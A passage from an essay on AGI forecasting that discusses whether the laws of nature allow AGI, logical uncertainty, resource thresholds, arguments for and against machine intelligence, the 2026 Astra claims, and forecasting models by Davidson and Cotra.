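If the laws of nature could have been different, there are possible worlds in which no machine can match a person, and we can assign the 30% to the hypothesis that we live in one of them. But some philosophers hold that the laws could not have been different. On that view, if our laws allow AGI, so do the laws of every possible world, and there are no worlds to assign the 30% to.

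Chalmers (2011), in *The Nature of Epistemic Space*, starts from a more familiar case. He doesn't know whether his great-grandfather and great-grandmother were second cousins, so for all he knows, either could be true. On the usual account of possible worlds, a person has the same ancestry in every world where they exist. The couple are therefore second cousins in every world that contains them or in none, so one of the two possibilities he can't rule out is true in no possible world.

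Chalmers therefore separates ways things might have been from ways things might be. He calls a maximally specific way things might be a "scenario". Every scenario is open to someone who knows nothing, and each thing a person learns rules some out. To give a credence to AGI's being possible, a person can then spread credence over the remaining scenarios, some with laws that allow AGI and some with laws that forbid it. This works even if some scenarios describe ways the world could not really have been. Chalmers rejects the view that the laws could not have been different, but he wanted an account of scenarios that its supporters could also accept.

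This solves only half of the problem, because in the main version of his account, a scenario can't include anything that pure reasoning could refute, however long the reasoning takes. His example is Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. The theorem is true in every scenario, including those that mathematicians couldn't rule out centuries before anyone proved it.

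If physicists found the complete laws of nature, and pure reasoning could show whether those laws allow AGI, then every scenario consistent with the laws would give the same answer. An ideal reasoner would be certain of that answer, but real physicists might argue about it for a century, and they would still want to give a probability such as 70%.

Chalmers suggests that less ideal reasoners need a larger space of scenarios, for example one that might exclude only what someone could refute within a certain number of steps. Jago, in *Logical Information and Epistemic Space*, proposes keeping every scenario that isn't obviously impossible, and adds that there isn't always a definite fact about what is obvious.

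Both suggestions are hard to make precise. If each statement in a scenario only has to be hard to refute by itself, a scenario can include both a difficult conjecture and its negation. If the statements also have to fit together, each short step of reasoning rules out a little more, until the scenarios exclude everything a very long proof could refute. Chalmers calls this perhaps the biggest open problem in the area.

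Either the laws allow advanced AI or they forbid it, and a forecaster can divide their confidence between the two. There is still no general theory of the finer cases within each, or of how a person should reason about them, but the forecaster doesn't need to wait for one.

### Uncertainty that thinking can remove

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a digit of pi to explain logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things a person already knows. In its example, a computer runs a program you know, but you may still be unsure of the output. If the input depends on a coin toss you didn't see, you have to find out how the coin landed. If the program calculates whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, you can work out the answer by thinking, without doing an experiment.

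Most people who haven't looked it up would be about 10% confident that the digit is a 7. Yet the standard rules of probability forbid this:

1. Suppose that the digit is in fact a 7. Then it is a 7 as a matter of mathematics, so it follows from any statement at all, including 1 + 1 = 2.
2. If B follows from A, the probability of B must be at least as high as the probability of A.
3. The probability that the digit is a 7 must therefore be at least as high as the probability that 1 + 1 = 2, which is 1.

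If the digit isn't a 7, the same reasoning gives a probability of 0. The rules assume that a reasonable person already knows all of mathematics.

The philosopher Ian Hacking offered a remedy in his 1967 article *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He proposed judging people's credences against the cases that they themselves can't rule out.

A Dutch book shows the difference. Suppose you pay 10p for a ticket that pays £1 if the digit is a 7, and the digit is actually a 3. Your ticket loses in every mathematically possible case, so you have accepted a guaranteed loss by the usual standard, but not by Hacking's, because you couldn't rule out a 7 when you bought it. Some bets are still guaranteed losses by Hacking's standard. If you pay 20p for such a ticket on each of the ten possible digits, you spend £2, and you know without calculating anything that you will get back exactly £1.

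The same defence applies to someone who pays 70p for a ticket that pays £1 if AGI is possible. If the laws of nature forbid AGI, the ticket was always worthless, but buying it was not irrational.

Hacking's standard permits a probability of 10% for a 7, but also 40%, as long as the probabilities of the other nine digits add up to 60%. Garrabrant and colleagues try to explain why 10% is better. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it's false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%. Traders buy and sell at these prices while a slow process proves one theorem after another. The reasoner meets their standard if no trader using a reasonably fast method can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

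For example, suppose the reasoner prices "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents for each of a thousand distant digits. A trader who sells one share in each takes in $200. If about a tenth of the digits turn out to be 7s, the trader pays out about $100, keeps the rest, and can repeat the trade on the next thousand. If the price were 5 cents, a trader could buy the shares for $50 and collect about $100. If there is no quick way to predict the digits, only prices close to 10 cents leave traders nothing to exploit.

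Garrabrant and colleagues describe a procedure that passes this test and prove that its probabilities become consistent in the limit. They call it impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and most of its good behaviour appears only in the very long run.

This work supports giving a probability to the possibility of AGI, but it doesn't support a specific number such as 70%. The 10% for a digit of pi comes from a long series of similar questions with known answers, while "do the laws of nature allow AGI?" belongs to no obvious series. The procedure would also require the question to be written as a statement in a formal language, which nobody has done. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a good reasoner avoids extreme confidence in a mathematical statement without a proof, and that advice does apply to AGI. A working AGI would be a proof of sorts that AGI is possible, and until somebody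 has one, complete certainty looks premature.

Logical uncertainty also explains how a forecast can change without any news. Doubts about AGI are probably partly about facts that nobody has observed yet, such as details of how brains work, and partly about what the known facts imply. A person who goes from 70% to 80% after a month of hard thinking may have learned something, even if no new evidence appeared that month.

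### How much would it take?

Confidence that the laws of physics allow AGI is little evidence that anyone could build it by 2040, which also depends on the resources available. Deutsch gives the example of turning a mass m of hydrogen into a mass M of gold, using energy of at most E. Relativity makes this impossible if E is less than (M − m)c², where c is the speed of light. Making gold that weighs one gram more than the hydrogen therefore takes at least about 90 trillion joules, or 25 gigawatt-hours, and presumably more.

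For any given amount of energy, the task is either possible or impossible. A line on a graph separating the possible cases from the impossible ones also shows how much energy the task requires, so the yes-or-no question becomes a question about an amount.

Deutsch also distinguishes tasks for which someone supplies the materials from tasks for which you have to find them yourself. He calls the second kind pharaonic, after the pharaoh in the Bible who made his slaves gather their own materials for bricks. Whether a pharaonic task is possible depends partly on local conditions. Building AGI by 2040 is a pharaonic task, since the developers have to find the chips, the electricity and the money.

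Let R be the least resources that would be enough to build AGI, and let A(t) be the resources that the best-equipped developer has at time t. If no amount would be enough, R is infinite. AGI is achievable at time t if R is no greater than A(t). As long as resources never shrink, anything achievable before t is still achievable at t, so

P(achievable by t) = P(R ≤ A(t)).

If resources might shrink, for instance because of a war, A(t) should be the largest amount that any developer has had at any time up to t.

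This invented example measures resources in multiples of what the largest AI project has today. The forecaster is 70% sure that some amount would be enough. Each cell gives the probability of one combination, and "yes" means that AGI is achievable in that case.

| Least resources needed (R) | 10 available in 2040 (30%) | 100 available (50%) | 1,000 available (20%) | Achievable by 2040, given R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
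| 10 (20%) | 6%, yes | 10%, yes | 4%, yes | 100% |
| 100 (30%) | 9%, no | 15%, yes | 6%, yes | 70% |
| 1,000 (20%) | 6%, no | 10%, no | 4%, yes | 20% |
| No amount is enough (30%) | 9%, no | 15%, no | 6%, no | 0% |

The "yes" cells add up to 45%. So this person is 70% confident that AGI is possible and 45% confident that it will be achievable by 2040. Neither figure is the probability that somebody will build it by then.

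If R means the least that would be enough for someone who knew the best method, it is a settled fact, like the digit of pi. A(2040) depends on elections, wars and investor sentiment, some of which may be truly random. If, for simplicity, we treat the percentages at the top of the columns as objective chances, then the chance that AGI will be achievable by 2040 is already 100%, 70%, 20% or 0%, depending on R. The forecaster's 45% is the weighted average of these.

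Another forecaster might be sure that R is 100 and give a 45% chance that anyone will have that much by 2040. A convincing study of how hard AGI is could move the first forecaster's probability anywhere from 0% to 100%, but the second would learn nothing new from it and should look at company budgets instead.

Real cases are more complicated in at least two ways. First, the forecaster filled in the table by multiplying the row and column percentages, which assumes that R and A(2040) are independent. They may not be, because if AGI needs fairly little, promising results may appear early and attract investors. If this raises the probability that A(2040) is at least 100 from 70% to 90% when R is 100, the total rises from 45% to 51%. Second, A(2040) isn't entirely random, because some of the power stations and chip factories that will matter in 2040 may already be under construction.

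Knowledge is a bigger complication, because better methods reduce the computing power needed to build AGI. In models that compare the computing power needed with the computing power available, a forecaster can either let R fall as methods improve or keep R fixed and count knowledge among the resources in A(t). Doing both would count the same progress twice. If the forecaster does neither, a developer with a thousand times today's computing power and no idea how to use it would count as able to build AGI.

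### Luck and ability

Such a developer might still succeed by accident. Would AGI have been achievable for them?

Philosophers have argued about the general version of this question. In *Abilities and Success*, Boylan considers the principle that anyone who does something can do it. This seems undeniable after the event, since we have to admit that someone who has just surfed a wave was able to surf it. But someone who says beforehand "I can surf that wave" is claiming that the ride is within their control, and succeeding by a fluke wouldn't show that it was.

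*Ability, control, and chance*, a 2021 blog post, describes a harder case, in which a machine fires a dart in a random direction once a minute. The question is whether the machine is able to hit the bull's-eye on its next throw, which will in fact miss. The author is somewhat tempted to answer yes, but suspects that this may come from thinking of the random direction as a kind of decision.

Boylan (2021), in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, concludes that the principle that success entails ability is false, but that two very similar ones are true: if someone has done something, they were able to do it, and if someone can't do something, they won't. Roughly, Boylan's theory is that a person can do something if there is an action open to them that will succeed if they take it. While the outcome of a throw is still open, a beginner at darts may have no such action. It would be wrong to say either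 that the beginner can hit the bull's-eye or that they can't, since saying they can't would imply that they won't.

The formula from the start of the report, P(built by T) = P(achievable) × P(built by T, given achievable), assumes that nobody can build what isn't achievable. If "achievable" means only that the laws of nature allow it, the assumption is safe, because even a lucky success obeys those laws. If it means that some developer could reliably bring it about, the assumption fails, because a developer could succeed by luck. Deutsch mentions that the parts of a car would, extremely rarely, assemble themselves through the random motion of their molecules. Such a car would prove that the laws of nature allow cars without proving that anyone could reliably make one.

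If "enough" means enough for a developer to control the result, the formula leaves out cases where a developer with too little builds AGI by luck. In the forecaster's table, AGI is achievable by 2040 in 45% of cases, no amount would be enough in 30%, and AGI is possible but every developer has too little in the remaining 25%. If someone builds AGI by 2040 in 80% of the achievable cases, the formula gives 0.45 × 0.8 = 36%. If a developer also gets lucky in 10% of the cases with too little, luck adds 0.25 × 0.1 = 2.5 percentage points, so the correct answer is 38.5%.

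The upper limit on a forecast also depends on how success relates to ability. If success always showed ability, someone who was 45% confident that developers will be able to build AGI by 2040 could be at most 45% confident that one of them will. If we assume only that people won't do what they can't do, the limit is 70%, because this rules out AGI only in the 30% of cases where developers can't build it.

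A more useful definition of "enough" resources would set a minimum chance of success, such as 50%, and the formula would add the probability of a lucky success separately. If any chance of success were enough, the formula would also cover lucky successes, because each would count as achievable. But a small team with a one-in-a-billion chance would count too, and the probability that AGI is achievable by 2040 could rise to nearly 70% without anyone becoming more likely to build it.

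## Arguments that machines can or cannot match human abilities

The forecaster in the resources table gave a 30% probability that no amount of resources would be enough to build AGI. Several well-known arguments could raise or lower that figure, but most of them are about a slightly different question. Some show at most that physics allows human-level intelligence, not that anyone could build it. Others, if they work, rule out AGI only on digital computers, or only in machines that learn from examples of human behaviour.

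### The brain as an existence proof

The shortest argument in favour has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Human intelligence is the work of the human brain.
2. The brain is a physical system that obeys the laws of nature.
3. So the laws of nature allow a physical system with human-level intelligence.

Dualists, who hold that the mind is something more than the physical brain, reject the first premise. Others have few grounds to object, but the conclusion is only that physical law allows machines to match human abilities. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who drew a stronger conclusion. He compared brains to birds, bats and insects, which showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it. But people in 1500 could see from birds that physics allowed flight, and they still had no way to build an aeroplane.

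The brain is also better evidence for some AI targets than for others. A perfect artificial copy of a brain would be no better than a person and might be very expensive, so it would not qualify as HLMI, which has to beat human workers on both quality and cost.

### The argument from evolution

One argument holds that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers who know what they are looking for can probably produce it too. This may help to show that somebody could build a machine with human abilities, and not only that physics allows one.

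In one version of the argument, engineers rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of evolution, with about 10²⁵ neurons, in one year would require between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶, and they calculated that even another century of growth at the usual rate wouldn't make computers fast enough. Engineers could skip much of evolution's work, such as the long contest between immune systems and parasites, but nobody knew whether that would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. This version therefore supports a claim about what someone could do with enough resources, but not about what will be achievable by 2040.

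The other version says only that a problem solved by blind evolution can't be extremely hard for engineers. Both versions assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck, and here they run into an observation selection effect. Compare two hypotheses:

- Human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life.
- It evolves on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them.

Under either hypothesis, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. If both hypotheses make an observation certain, the observation gives no reason to prefer one of them.

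That reasoning depends on a disputed rule. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a story in which God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. You are one of these people and know nothing else. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all observers who exist. There would be people like you either way, so your probability for tails stays at 50%. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads.

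Applied to evolution, the Self-Indication Assumption multiplies the odds of the "most planets" hypothesis over its rival by 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which would outweigh any biological evidence to the contrary. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from almost no biological information. Another strange result of the assumption is that anyone who starts with even the slightest credence that there are infinitely many observers like us must end up certain of it.

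Without the Self-Indication Assumption, the argument has to rely on details of the evolutionary record that the selection effect doesn't explain. One is that some abilities evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants became clever separately from us too. Our existence guarantees only that these abilities evolved in our own ancestors, so their appearance elsewhere suggests that they aren't very hard to evolve. But the worm already had a nervous system, which may have been the unlikely step, and an octopus's kind of intelligence may not be able to develop to a human level.

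The timing of our evolution also suggests that there were probably only a few hard steps. If evolution had to complete n steps in order, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing them all within time t is proportional to tⁿ. Earth produced us after about 4.5 billion years and may have had roughly 1.1 billion habitable years left. Among Earth-like planets that succeed, the share that succeed as early as we did is therefore about (4.5/5.6)ⁿ. This is about half for three hard steps, a fifth for seven, and one in three billion for a hundred. The same model makes it very likely that no more than one hard step came in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

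A few hard steps in evolution could still make intelligence extremely rare. Shulman and Bostrom accept that the evidence is compatible with this, but conclude that the evolutionary argument should still raise our confidence in human-level AI. They seem right, because the evidence is strongest for the period after nervous systems appeared, which probably matters most to engineers. Engineers would not have to repeat an earlier step such as the origin of the cell, even if it was very unlikely.

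### Gödel's theorem and complex systems

In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas argued that no machine can equal the human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books. It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Take any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer program could list. There is a sentence about whole numbers, G, that these axioms can't prove, although G is true if the axioms are consistent. The argument then runs:

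1. Suppose a computer could prove exactly what a human mathematician can prove. Its proofs would correspond to some set of axioms, F.
2. If F is consistent, the computer can't prove the sentence G for F.
3. The mathematician can see that F is consistent, and therefore that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can prove something that the computer can't, which contradicts step 1.

The usual objection is to step 3, and Hilary Putnam had already raised it against an earlier version of the argument in 1960. Gödel's theorem shows that if F is consistent, then G is true, and a computer can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent, and F would have to capture everything the mathematician could ever prove. Nobody has shown that people can know their own reasoning is consistent, and since mathematicians make mistakes, it may not be.

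Even if the argument is sound, it would show only that no computer exactly matches an idealised mathematician. A computer could still do most jobs, or beat most mathematicians. OpenAI says that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. That doesn't refute Lucas or Penrose, who made no prediction about test scores. Penrose also thinks that the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can simulate, but even if he is right, people might be able to build some other device that uses those processes.

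In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that a computer could have human-level intelligence only if it ran an adequate mathematical model of the human brain and nervous system. The brain and nervous system form a complex system, in which the parts and their interactions keep changing, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that mathematics can't model such systems well enough. If they are right, AGI on a computer is impossible whatever the budget.

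The argument that machines cannot match human abilities is weakest where it assumes that a machine needs a model of the brain to do what the brain does. Chess programs beat grandmasters without modelling their neurons, and evolution produced brains without a model of anything. A machine can also imitate something without being able to predict it. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a particular day next year, but a computer can simulate a year of realistic London weather. Likewise, a machine that does an accountant's job has to behave like a competent accountant, but it doesn't have to predict what any particular accountant would do.

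Landgrebe and Smith anticipate the objection that machines can learn from examples instead. They answer that learning works only if new cases resemble the old ones, and human life keeps producing cases that don't. This is a real difficulty, but machines have made progress on it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra worked out the rules and aims of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, as ARC Prize points out, so doing well at them is only weak evidence that a machine can cope with the real world.

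### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

The most precise recent argument against AGI comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so a machine could in principle do it, but they deny that anyone could create such a machine in practice by machine learning.

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who collects examples of what people do in different situations and wants a program that behaves similarly. Her data are perfect, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The program has to do only slightly better than chance. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like in some situation, a random choice succeeds 5% of the time, and her program has to beat that by a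 margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations become more complex. The paper argues that her problem is still intractable, meaning that the time and data it needs grow astronomically with the complexity of the situations.

The proof works by turning a known hard problem into hers:

1. You can draw examples from some source, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara has proved that finding out which is intractable.
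2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked.
3. Give her method the examples from step 1, and test the programs it produces on new examples. If one of them clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If none does after enough attempts, there almost certainly isn't one.
4. Her method would therefore solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible. So she has no such method.

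Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. Their argument goes further than the other arguments against AGI because it applies to what particular developers could do by a particular date, but it is narrower because it covers only systems created by learning from examples of human behaviour.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap at step 3. The examples in Hirahara's problem can come from almost any source, but Dr. Ingenia's method only needs to work for human behaviour, which is highly structured. People who play chess, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. Her method might work on human behaviour but fail on Hirahara's examples, so step 4 doesn't follow. Guerzhoy adds that if the proof worked, it would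 also show that machines can't learn to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, which they learned to do years ago. It would even show that they can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

A defender of the theorem could reply that people sometimes follow procedures that nobody could work out from the results, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. Guerzhoy answers that people usually do this with pen and paper. If the examples include the written steps, learning may become much easier, and if they leave the steps out, the problem is no longer natural. He claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour intractable to learn, not that it is easy to learn. That seems enough to defeat the theorem as a proof about AGI.

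*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in a psychology journal, still treats the theorem as established and predicts that the sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. Even a repaired theorem might not change an ordinary forecast much, because someone who gives AGI a 54% probability by 2040 needs only a method that might succeed. Van Rooij and colleagues aimed their theorem at people who call AGI inevitable, and they argue that such people need a method that is bound to succeed.

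### Using an argument that might be wrong

Few readers can check a proof like this for themselves, and experts make mistakes too. Suppose you read an argument that AGI is impossible and, after hearing the replies, still give it a 5% probability of being sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows. If it isn't sound, AGI might be impossible for some other reason, and you put that at 2%. Then:

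P(impossible) = P(argument sound) + P(not sound) × P(impossible, given not sound)

= 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069.

It is reasonable to be 6.9% confident that AGI is impossible. This number is a degree of belief, because the laws of nature already determine whether AGI is possible. Most of it comes from the possibility that an argument for impossibility is right even though it seems wrong.

If a good reply then convinces you that the argument has only a 0.5% probability of being sound, the total drops to about 2.5%. No reply to this argument can bring the total below 2%, because refuting an argument for impossibility removes a reason for doubt without showing that anyone can build AGI.

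The formula assumes that a sound argument would prove exactly what you are asking about. The argument by van Rooij and colleagues, if sound, would rule out only one route to AGI. If you think there would then be a 40% probability that no other route works, you have to multiply the 5% for their argument by 0.4, and the total becomes 0.02 + 0.019 = 0.039, or 3.9%.

With several arguments, the total depends on whether more than one could be sound. Suppose there are three, each with a 5% probability of being sound, and the probability is still 2% if none is. If they must all be sound or all be unsound, the total is still 6.9%. If at most one can be sound, it is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.02 = 16.7%.

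The same method works for arguments that AGI is possible. Someone who thinks the evolutionary argument is 80% likely to be sound, and who would be 60% confident that AGI is possible if the argument were unsound, should be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 92% confident overall.

### One success and many failures

A single working AGI would prove that AGI is possible, but failed attempts can't prove it impossible, however many there are, because each uses a particular method, budget and team, and a different combination might have worked.

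Failures are still evidence, but mainly against the idea that AGI is easy. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to AGI being impossible, 25% to each yearly attempt having a 20% chance of success, and 25% to each attempt having a 0.1% chance. Fifty failures in a row would nearly eliminate the 20% hypothesis, because the chance of that many failures would be only about 0.001% if it were true. They would hardly affect the 0.1% hypothesis, under which the chance would be 95%. The forecaster's credence that AGI is possible would fall from 50% to about 32%, nearly all of it on the hypothesis that AGI is possible but very hard.

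To be nearly certain that AGI is impossible, people would need a theory that rules it out, as the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion machines. The arguments of Penrose, of Landgrebe and Smith, and of van Rooij and colleagues therefore deserve attention even from readers who expect them to fail.

One model's success can quickly settle a narrower question about whether machines can do something. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, its set of puzzle games, ARC Prize expected machines to keep needing more moves than people, even in games they could finish. In September 2026, the model Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels.

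### Has somebody already built it?

People must agree that a system is AGI before it can prove that AGI is possible. When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". At the same briefing, he acknowledged that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

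OpenAI cited a score of 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize confirmed the score, but for a set-up that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard software ARC Prize uses to compare all models, which let it carry forward only its own notes. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone and said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It had said when it launched the ARC-AGI-3 games that a perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI.

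The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, answered Huang within hours. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, he complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Fortune (2026) reports that he also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. But he didn't dismiss the model. *On Progress Toward AGI*, by gleem, quotes a post in which Marcus says that reports suggest "a genuine advance".

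Marcus was not arguing that AGI is impossible either. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) says he doubts that large language models will ever deliver the promised revolution but thinks that AGI could. His disagreement with Huang is therefore mostly about whether to call a machine like Astra "AGI".

Other critics also focused on the term AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected in Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The computer scientist Toby Walsh applied a stricter standard, matching all human cognitive abilities, and said he was confident that an eight-year-old could beat Astra at something trivial. Even OpenAI's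 chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

A narrower definition makes the dispute easier to check. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He judges that Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model from Anthropic, is "almost" there but still falls well behind people in important areas. Mollick says this definition leaves out most actual jobs, so a system could meet it and still be far from HLMI.

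Better definitions won't remove every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data, even when they use the same definition. But anyone who became more confident in September 2026 that AGI is possible should be able to say whether they had learned something new about what a machine can do or had decided to call that machine AGI.

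## What forecasting models spread probability over

A forecasting model can make such changes of mind easier to trace, because anyone who revises its answer has to change one of its inputs. Four models from 2020 to 2023 took different approaches. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI and when a developer could afford it. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) treated each year of AI research as an attempt that might have succeeded. Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the source of the six steps that Bates borrowed, starts with the probability that certain advanced systems become possible and affordable. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) multiplied the probabilities of ten steps. Cotra, Davidson and Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now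 called Coefficient Giving, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for its essay contest.

| Model | Cases that share the probability | Event | Result | Kind of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Amounts of computation that might be enough | Someone can afford enough by 2050 | 47% | Feasibility |
| Davidson | Possible success rates per year of research | Someone builds AGI by the end of 2036 | 8% | Occurrence |
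| Carlsmith | Success or failure at each of six steps | First step: the systems are possible and financially feasible by 2070 | 65% | Feasibility |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Success or failure at each of ten steps | Transformative AGI is in use at scale by 2043 | 0.4% | Occurrence |

Nobody can put these results in order from optimist to pessimist, since they have four different deadlines and four different events.

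### Years of research as trials

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI research and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked how confident they should be in 2021 that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036. By AGI, Davidson means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

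In the simplest version, every year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p. The forecaster spreads credence over the possible values of p, much as Ben did over his two hypotheses about yearly attempts, and shifts it towards the low values as failures add up. Davidson calls his probabilities "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances". Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the model, also distinguishes p from the forecaster's belief about p. Davidson claims only that the resulting forecasts are reasonable for somebody who knows so little, not that research really is a series of identical trials.

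He started from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace initially treated all values of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the probability that the next trial succeeds is then 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, this gives 1/66 for the following year and about 20% for success by 2036. But applied in 1956, the same rule gives a 50% probability of AGI within a year and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly.

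Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the probability that the first trial succeeds. If it is 1/N, then in his main version the probability after n failures is

P(success on the next trial) = 1/(N + n).

The forecaster starts as if they had already seen N trials, one of which succeeded, and each real failure adds another trial.

This choice affects the result more than any other input. Davidson based it on how often people had reached comparable goals, such as building an ambitious technology that a whole scientific field was pursuing, inventing something that transformed work, or resolving a famous mathematical conjecture. He chose 1/300, with a plausible range from 1/1000 to 1/100. That gives a probability of about 4% by 2036, with a range from 1.5% to 9%.

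Instead of counting each year as a trial, Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in either the total years of work by AI researchers or the computation used for the largest AI system. His central estimate rose to 8% with researchers' work and 15% with computation. Both were growing fast, so many more trials would fit into the years before 2036. The computation estimate was also higher because he gave half the weight to a much later starting date, which removes most of the past failures. He combined the three versions, set aside 10% for AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8%. Less optimistic inputs gave 1%, and more optimistic inputs gave 18%.

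In 2021, Davidson calculated that his 8% probability of AGI by 2036 should fall to 4.6% if 2025 passed without AGI. Under his model, five years of enormous improvement in AI systems made AGI by 2036 less likely, because the model only takes into account whether AGI exists yet. Davidson listed this as a weakness and noted that some people would consider the missing evidence the most important kind. A reader in 2026 has that evidence, so neither figure is a good forecast for them, but Davidson's findings about past failures are still useful.

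### What seventy failures say about impossibility

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/300 and 70 years go by without AGI. The first year fails with probability 299/300. The chance of success then drops to 1/301, so the second year fails with probability 300/301, and so on. The probability of 70 failures in a row is

299/300 × 300/301 × 301/302 × ... × 368/369 = 299/369, or about 0.81,

because every number on top except the first cancels the number below the line just before it.

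Now give a 10% prior probability to AGI being impossible, in which case 70 failures were certain. The updated probability is

P(impossible, given 70 failures) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.81) = 0.12.

Seventy years of failure to build AGI raise the probability that it is impossible from 10% to 12%. The increase is small because a forecaster who starts with a 1/300 chance of success in the first year, if AGI is possible, also sees an even chance that it will take more than 299 years.

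Davidson ran a similar calculation with 64 failures and a 20% prior probability of impossibility:

| First-trial probability | Probability of impossibility by 2020 | AGI by 2036, with the 20% doubt | AGI by 2036, if certainly possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

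The third column rises and then falls. For someone who gave the first year a 10% chance of success, 64 failures are strong evidence that success was never possible, so the most optimistic person in 1956 ends up with a lower forecast than a moderate optimist. Davidson thought such a large shift towards impossibility was implausible and took it as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

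People who now doubt whether AGI is possible therefore can't have got much of their doubt from the field's long record of failure, unless they think it was reasonable in 1956 to expect quick success. Most of their doubt must come from other sources, such as the arguments of Penrose or of Landgrebe and Smith.

### How much computation is enough

Cotra left the record of failure aside and asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies were running. Her calculation has the form of the threshold formula, P(R ≤ A(t)). R is the computation needed with the methods of 2020, and A(t) is the computation a developer can afford in year t, adjusted for better methods.

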